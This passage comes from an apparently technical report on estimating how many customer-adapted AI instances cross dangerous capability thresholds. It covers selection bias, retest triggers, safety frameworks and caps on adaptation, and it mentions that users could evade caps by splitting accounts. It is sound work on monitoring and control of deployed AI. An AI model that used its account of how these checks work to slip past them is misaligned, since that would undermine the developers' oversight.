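Noise has the opposite effect on the instance that comes first, since it has probably had good luck as well as high ability. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average size of this error when true values and noise are both normally distributed:

average overstatement = √(V(1 - λ)) × m_N.

Here V is the variance of the error in a score, λ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences, and m_N is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of m_N is about 1.5 for ten draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000, so a larger census makes the problem worse.

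Suppose again that learning in the example fleet stops at 1,000 hours, and that the 32 most adapted instances all have a true score of 0.76. Because their true scores are the same, λ is 0. With 100 tasks per instance, the standard deviation of the error is 0.043 and m_32 is 2.07. The highest measured score will average about 0.85, although no instance has a true score as high as 0.8.

Real differences between candidates reduce this bias. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that the bias is largest when all candidates are equally good, and that it vanishes with enough data if one candidate is truly the best. In the example fleet's exponential tail, the true log-odds are on average lower than the measured log-odds by α/β times the noise variance. With 100 tasks and a noise standard deviation of 0.25 in log-odds, the difference is 0.19,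 so a measured score of 0.85 corresponds to a true score of about 0.82.

To correct for this, the developer should retest the instances selected by the first test and use only the second score as the estimate. Averaging the two scores would keep half of the first test's luck. The developer should also retest instances that scored somewhat below the threshold, because an instance with a true score of 0.82 has about a one in four chance of scoring below 0.8 on 100 tasks. Retesting every instance that scored above 0.7 would mean retesting about 200 of the top 1,000.

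A second test won't remove errors it shares with the first. Suppose k graders score each answer, and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is ρ + (1 - ρ)/k times that of one grader. Arbuzov calculates that with ρ at 0.9, twelve graders remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Correlation this high could easily occur if the graders are language models with similar training. If possible, the second test should therefore use a different kind of grader as well as new tasks.

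### Building a heavily adapted instance in the laboratory

A developer can also build a highly capable instance itself instead of testing its customers' instances. Wallace and colleagues did this before OpenAI released gpt-oss. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity, using OpenAI's best internal methods for reinforcement learning. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, access to specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

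Overall, the resulting models scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged below its capability thresholds in both fields. This contributed to the decision to release the weights. OpenAI could not have taken a census, since no customer had an instance yet and it would have no logs from the copies people later ran themselves.

Wallace and colleagues describe the aim as finding the ceiling for misuse. A laboratory-built instance shows only that a certain level of capability is reachable, so its score is a lower limit on what adaptation can achieve. It is an upper limit for the fleet only if no customer has better data, better methods or more time. That is plausible for a short period of training, because the developer knows its own model best, but less plausible for long use, because a security firm may have years of private incident records that no laboratory can reproduce.

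The experiment also covered only some kinds of adaptation. It relied mainly on reinforcement learning, with brief trials of other training and of additional software around the model, and no agent accumulated memory over months of work. One agent would have to run for about 14 months without a break to match the 10,000-hour instance in the example fleet. A hundred agents with a shared memory could reach the same total in just over four days, but it is unclear whether they would learn as much as one agent that builds on its own earlier work.

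A single build can also be unrepresentative, as the repeated runs by Ye and colleagues suggest. If the standard deviation among instances with equal volume is 0.5, most instances with 10,000 hours in the example fleet would score between 0.79 and 0.96. The developer should build several instances, with different task orders, and report the full range of scores.

| Approach | What it estimates | What it assumes | How it can fail |
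| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census | Capability of each tested instance today | Volume roughly ranks instances by capability | Capable instances have low recorded volume, or their owners refuse access |
| Extrapolation from a sample | Number of instances above the threshold, including untested ones | The fitted tail continues beyond the highest scores | The curve is wrong, or the sample misses a rare group |
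| Laboratory construction | A level that a determined user could reach | The laboratory adapts models at least as well as any user | A user has better data or methods |

For a developer with good logs and access to its customers' instances, the census should be the main method, because it requires the least extrapolation for the instances most likely to be dangerous. Construction is more useful before release, or when customers run their own copies. The developer still has to extrapolate to instances below the volume cut-off, but much less far than it would from a random sample of the whole fleet.

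No developer appears to have published such a census. The first one would also test the other two methods. If a customer's instance scored above the laboratory's best build, the laboratory score could no longer be treated as an upper limit. If the census found 46 dangerous instances where a tail fit had predicted five, the developer would know not to rely on that fit for the rest of the fleet.

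## How the tail grows between tests, and what a safety decision needs

A census or a tail fit describes a fleet on one date. The number of instances above the capability threshold can rise substantially before the next test, and a safety decision has to allow for that growth.

### What moves the top of a fleet

The top of a fleet moves when the fleet gains instances, when each instance gains volume, when the learning curve changes, or when the developer replaces the base model. For growth in instances or volume, the power law gives exact factors. Let N be the number of instances, m the lowest volume, and v_T the volume at which an instance reaches the threshold (1,600 hours in the example fleet). Then

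number above the threshold = N × (v_T/m)^(-α).

If the fleet becomes g times as large and the distribution of volume stays the same, N becomes gN, so the number above the threshold is also multiplied by g. If every volume is instead multiplied by g, m becomes gm, and the formula gives

N × (v_T/(gm))^(-α) = g^α × N × (v_T/m)^(-α).

Doubling the example fleet therefore raises the number from 16 to about 31. Doubling every volume raises it to about 44, because 2^1.5 is 2.83.

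The top level grows much more slowly. Take the typical top level to be the one that a single instance exceeds on average. It belongs to a volume of m × N^(1/α), and on the learning curve the log-odds are β ln(v/v0), where v0 is the halfway volume. So

typical top log-odds = β ln(m/v0) + (β/α) ln N.

Multiplying the fleet by g adds (β/α) ln g to this, and multiplying every volume by g adds β ln g. Doubling the fleet therefore adds 0.23, and doubling every volume adds 0.35.

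| Change in the example fleet | Instances above 0.8 | Typical top log-odds | Typical top score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16 | 2.30 | 0.909 |
| Twice as many instances | 31 | 2.53 | 0.926 |
| Twice the volume in every instance | 44 | 2.65 | 0.934 |
| Both | 88 | 2.88 | 0.947 |
| Learning-curve exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.5 | 31 | 2.76 | 0.941 |
| New base model that adds 1 to all log-odds | 314 | 3.30 | 0.965 |

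A developer who tracked only the best score would see it rise from 0.91 to 0.95 but would miss the more than fivefold increase in the number of dangerous instances.

A new base model has the largest effect in the table. If it adds d to every instance's log-odds, it multiplies the number of instances above the threshold by e^(αd/β), which is e^(3d) here. This happens on the day of the switch if customers' memories and skills carry over, whereas growth in volume takes months.

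The growth formulas simplify how real fleets grow. New accounts start with almost no adaptation, so doubling the number of users doubles the number of dangerous instances only once the new accounts have adapted as much as the existing ones. Multiplying every volume by the same factor is realistic if each user works at a constant rate and all users started at about the same time. If every instance instead gained 100 hours, the median would rise from 1.6 hours to about 102, but the number above the threshold would rise only from 16 to 17.

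A thinner tail contains fewer dangerous instances, but their number can grow by a larger factor. With the exponential cutoff at 2,000 hours described earlier, the fleet has 7 instances above the threshold instead of 16. Doubling every volume raises the number to 30, a factor of 4.2, compared with 2.8 without the cutoff.

### When to test again

Under the power law, when the number of instances or their volume grows, the number of instances above a high volume rises by the same factor at every high volume. The developer can therefore use its logs to track how fast the dangerous group grows without knowing the value of α, the shape of the learning curve, or which instances are dangerous. After each test, it records how many instances exceed a high reference volume, and it tests again when that number has doubled.

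Two reference volumes are safer than one because the shape of the tail can change. In the example with the cutoff, doubling every volume multiplies the number above 100 hours by 2.9 and the number above 1,000 hours by 3.6, which is closer to the true factor of 4.2. The developer should finish a new test by the time either number has doubled. If the numbers grow by 10 percent a month and a test takes six weeks, the test should start when either number has grown by a factor of 1.73.

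Suppose one developer follows this rule and another tests every six months, both starting in month 2. Suppose also that all users started when the product was released and work at constant rates, so that the number of dangerous instances grows as the product's age to the power 1.5. The developer with the fixed interval tests again in month 8, by which time the number has grown eightfold. It also tests in months 26 and 32, between which the number grows by only about a third. The developer following the growth rule tests again at roughly months 3, 5, 8, 13, 20 and 32. Both run about the same number of tests over the first 32 months, but the growth rule puts more of them early, when the fleet changes fastest.

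Median use would be a poor trigger. Suppose every instance in the example fleet doubles its hours while a million new users join with one hour each. The median falls from 1.6 hours to 1, so a rule based on it would not fire, but the number of dangerous instances rises from 16 to 44. The median can also change little when use shifts among existing users. If the tail index falls from 1.5 to 1.3, the median rises by 7 percent, while the number of instances above the threshold more than quadruples, to 68. Similarly, the median length of Claude Code's turns, discussed earlier, stayed stable while the 99.9th percentile rose.

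A rule based on volume can't detect changes in the learning curve or the base model, so those changes need their own triggers. Before releasing a new base model, the developer could copy 100 heavily adapted instances and test each copy with both the old and new models. With 100 tasks per test, the average difference in log-odds would have a standard error of about 0.035, small enough to detect a shift of 0.1. A shift of that size would multiply the number of dangerous instances by 1.35. Testing at fixed intervals is still useful as a backstop, because users may find better ways to teach their agents without spending more hours.

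### What current frameworks require after deployment

Anthropic once used both growth and time to decide when to reassess its models. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from October 2024 it did so after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements after training. Both triggers concerned Anthropic's own work on the models, not what customers added.

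The time limit was originally three months. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it finished one round of tests three days late because its staff were improving their methods, and that it lengthened the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. A growth rule that triggered tests every few weeks would create the same pressure to rush. It would be more workable if each trigger led to a quick test and thorough tests were run less often.

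Under version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. It also publishes an analysis between reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy has no provision for individual adapted instances, so an instance could cross a capability threshold through a customer's use without triggering an analysis, although the next regular report could take it into account.

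OpenAI's published terms also centre on models and systems. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges, and calls for tests it can run more often because models now sometimes improve without a major training run. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company treats the capability found in any single attempt to draw it out as a lower bound, and combines cheap, frequent tests with rarer, more rigorous ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for European and Californian law, applies its risk process to "covered models".

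These terms may change. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the existing version and concluded that the Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if given the right tools and access. Once a base model crosses a threshold, the stronger safeguards apply to the whole fleet, so growth in the tail matters most for models that are still somewhat below one.

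The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and it has the most detailed terms on reassessment. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, providers of the most advanced models monitor them after release and run light evaluations throughout their life, at trigger points the providers define by measures such as time, training compute or user access. Providers must update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for acceptable risk no longer holds. Such grounds include material changes in how people use the model or in its capability, through further training or new tools. Providers must update the report for their most capable models at least every six months.

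None of the chapter's commitments on evaluation, monitoring or reporting refers to an individual customer's adapted instance. A provider could still apply them to a fleet, since growth in the number of heavily adapted instances would fit the definition of a trigger point. But the six-month update isn't required if the model's capabilities have not changed. A provider might claim this exemption because the weights are the same, even though customers' instances have accumulated six months of memories. Whether the exemption applies depends on whether "the model" includes what its users have added.

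The chapter also requires a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation, capability gains after the assessment, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. It leaves the size of the margin to the provider.

### Upper limits and margins

A developer's best estimate of the number of dangerous instances is a poor basis for a decision, because the true number could easily be higher. In the worked example that fitted an exponential tail, the estimate was 16 instances, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 60. If the developer will retest when the number has doubled, it should plan for up to 120 instances before then. A census narrows the interval, but the developer must still allow for growth between tests.

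The decision should also use both the number of instances above the threshold and the highest capability level among them. If each dangerous instance has the same small chance of theft or misuse, the expected number of incidents is proportional to the number of dangerous instances. The highest level determines how serious an attack could be. Sixteen instances that barely exceed 0.8 are less dangerous than 16 that score 0.95, but a count alone would not distinguish them.

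If no instance exceeds the threshold yet, the developer needs a lower action level at which it starts to prepare safeguards. It can calculate the margin between the two by adding three allowances in log-odds. The first is for growth between tests. If the growth rule triggers a retest when the number of instances above a reference volume doubles, the top level rises by (β/α) ln 2, or 0.23, before the retest, whether the growth comes from more instances or more volume. The second is for sampling error, which in a 100-task test could make the measured level too low by another 0.41, at 95 percent confidence. The third is 0.3 for weak elicitation, which is a guess. The threshold of 0.8 is 1.39 in log-odds, so subtracting the total of 0.94 gives an action level of 0.45, or a score of 0.61.

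This margin protects against growth in the instances already tested, but a new instance could exceed them all. Among a million new instances with the example fleet's distribution, there is a 5 percent chance that the best one will be at least one unit of log-odds above the typical top level. The developer can reduce this risk by testing each instance when its volume first passes the census cut-off instead of waiting for the next full census.

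Anthropic's experience suggests that margins are hard to justify in advance. The first version of its policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between tests and dangerous capability. Anthropic later acknowledged that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, and replaced the fixed number with informal estimates. The part of the margin that covers growth in adaptation volume is easier to justify, because a developer can measure that growth directly. The allowances for weak elicitation and for changes in the learning curve, like Anthropic's buffer, can't be predicted with confidence. A developer should publish each part separately, so that outsiders can dispute the guesses without rejecting the rest.

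### The costs of a false alarm and a miss

How cautious the upper limit should be depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let F be the cost of imposing safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and M the additional cost of failing to impose them when they are needed. If P is the probability that they are needed, the developer should impose them when P × M is greater than (1 - P) × F, which means when

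P > F/(F + M).

Suppose that safeguards are necessary if more than 10 instances will exceed the threshold before the next test. Needless identity checks and monitoring would cost $3 million, and a miss would cost $150 million. The developer should add the safeguards if P, the probability that more than 10 instances will exceed the threshold, is above 3/153, or about 2 percent. It can go without them only if a 98 percent upper limit on the number of such instances is 10 or lower. The usual one-sided limit of 95 percent would be right if a miss cost 19 times as much as a false alarm.

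The tail fit with an upper end of 60 fails this test, but the developer doesn't have to choose immediately between safeguards and inaction. At the earlier illustrative price of $200 per test, a census of the top 1,000 instances costs $200,000, which is worth paying if the census has more than a one-in-15 chance of showing that safeguards costing $3 million are unnecessary. The developer could impose the safeguards while the census runs and lift them if the result is reassuring.

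A miss is harder to reverse than a false alarm. It lasts at least until the next test, and before then someone may copy a dangerous instance's memory to a place the developer can't reach. But false alarms do more harm if they are frequent. If each monthly test had an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be 46 percent, and staff and customers might start to ignore the warnings.

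The formula is less useful for catastrophic harm, because estimates of M can differ by large factors. If M were $1.5 billion instead of $150 million, the developer would need a 99.8 percent upper limit. At that level, the limit from a tail fit depends almost entirely on whether the chosen curve is correct, which 100 high scores can't establish. The developer therefore has good reason to look for safeguards that depend less on estimation.

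### Limiting adaptation instead

A developer could cap the volume of adaptation in any one instance, so that the tail of volume would end at a known point. If every instance in the example fleet followed the learning curve exactly, a cap of 1,000 hours would keep all scores at or below 0.76.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for a similar approach. In Perrier's model, an AI system stays safe until some control parameter, such as computing resources, passes a critical value, and then jumps to a much more harmful state. Perrier suggests monitoring such parameters and keeping their distribution away from the critical value. The paper has no data, and its main theorem relies on contradictory assumptions, since it requires losses to be largest just past the critical value but also to grow from there. The advice could still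 be sound without the theorem, but only if the critical value is known and roughly the same for every system.

Adaptation volume doesn't have such a value, because instances with equal volumes differ in capability. With the spread assumed in the census calculations, most of the 48 dangerous instances have less than 1,600 hours, so a high cap does little:

| Cap (hours) | Instances the cap affects | Instances still above 0.8 |
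| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 41 |
| 464 | 100 | 29 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 46 | 3,200 | 1 |

A cap low enough to work affects only the heaviest users. A 100-hour cap would not affect 99.9 percent of the fleet, but it would remove two-thirds of all the adaptation in the other 1,000 instances. The owners of those instances may be among the developer's best customers, so the developer would be under pressure to raise the cap or grant exceptions, and the exceptions would go to the instances that most need testing.

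Limiting the size of the memory would be easier to enforce than counting hours, but its effect on capability is harder to predict, because a small memory of general rules may keep most of what was useful in a large one. The limit also would not cover capability gained by fine-tuning the weights.

Users can evade either limit by splitting their work across accounts and copying notes between them. They could evade a census the same way, but ordinary users have little reason to do so just to avoid a test. A cap gives every heavy user a reason, which would make the developer's logs less reliable for estimating the tail.

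A checkpoint is less restrictive than a cap. The developer could pause an instance's learning at 100 hours until it passes a capability test, and again each time its volume doubles. An instance would need seven tests to get to 10,000 hours, and the example fleet would need about 1,550 to reach its present volumes. On the learning curve, log-odds rise by at most 0.35 between tests, so the developer would know how much growth its margin must cover. That limit would no longer hold with a new base model, so the developer would have to retest every instance above 100 hours before moving it to the new model.
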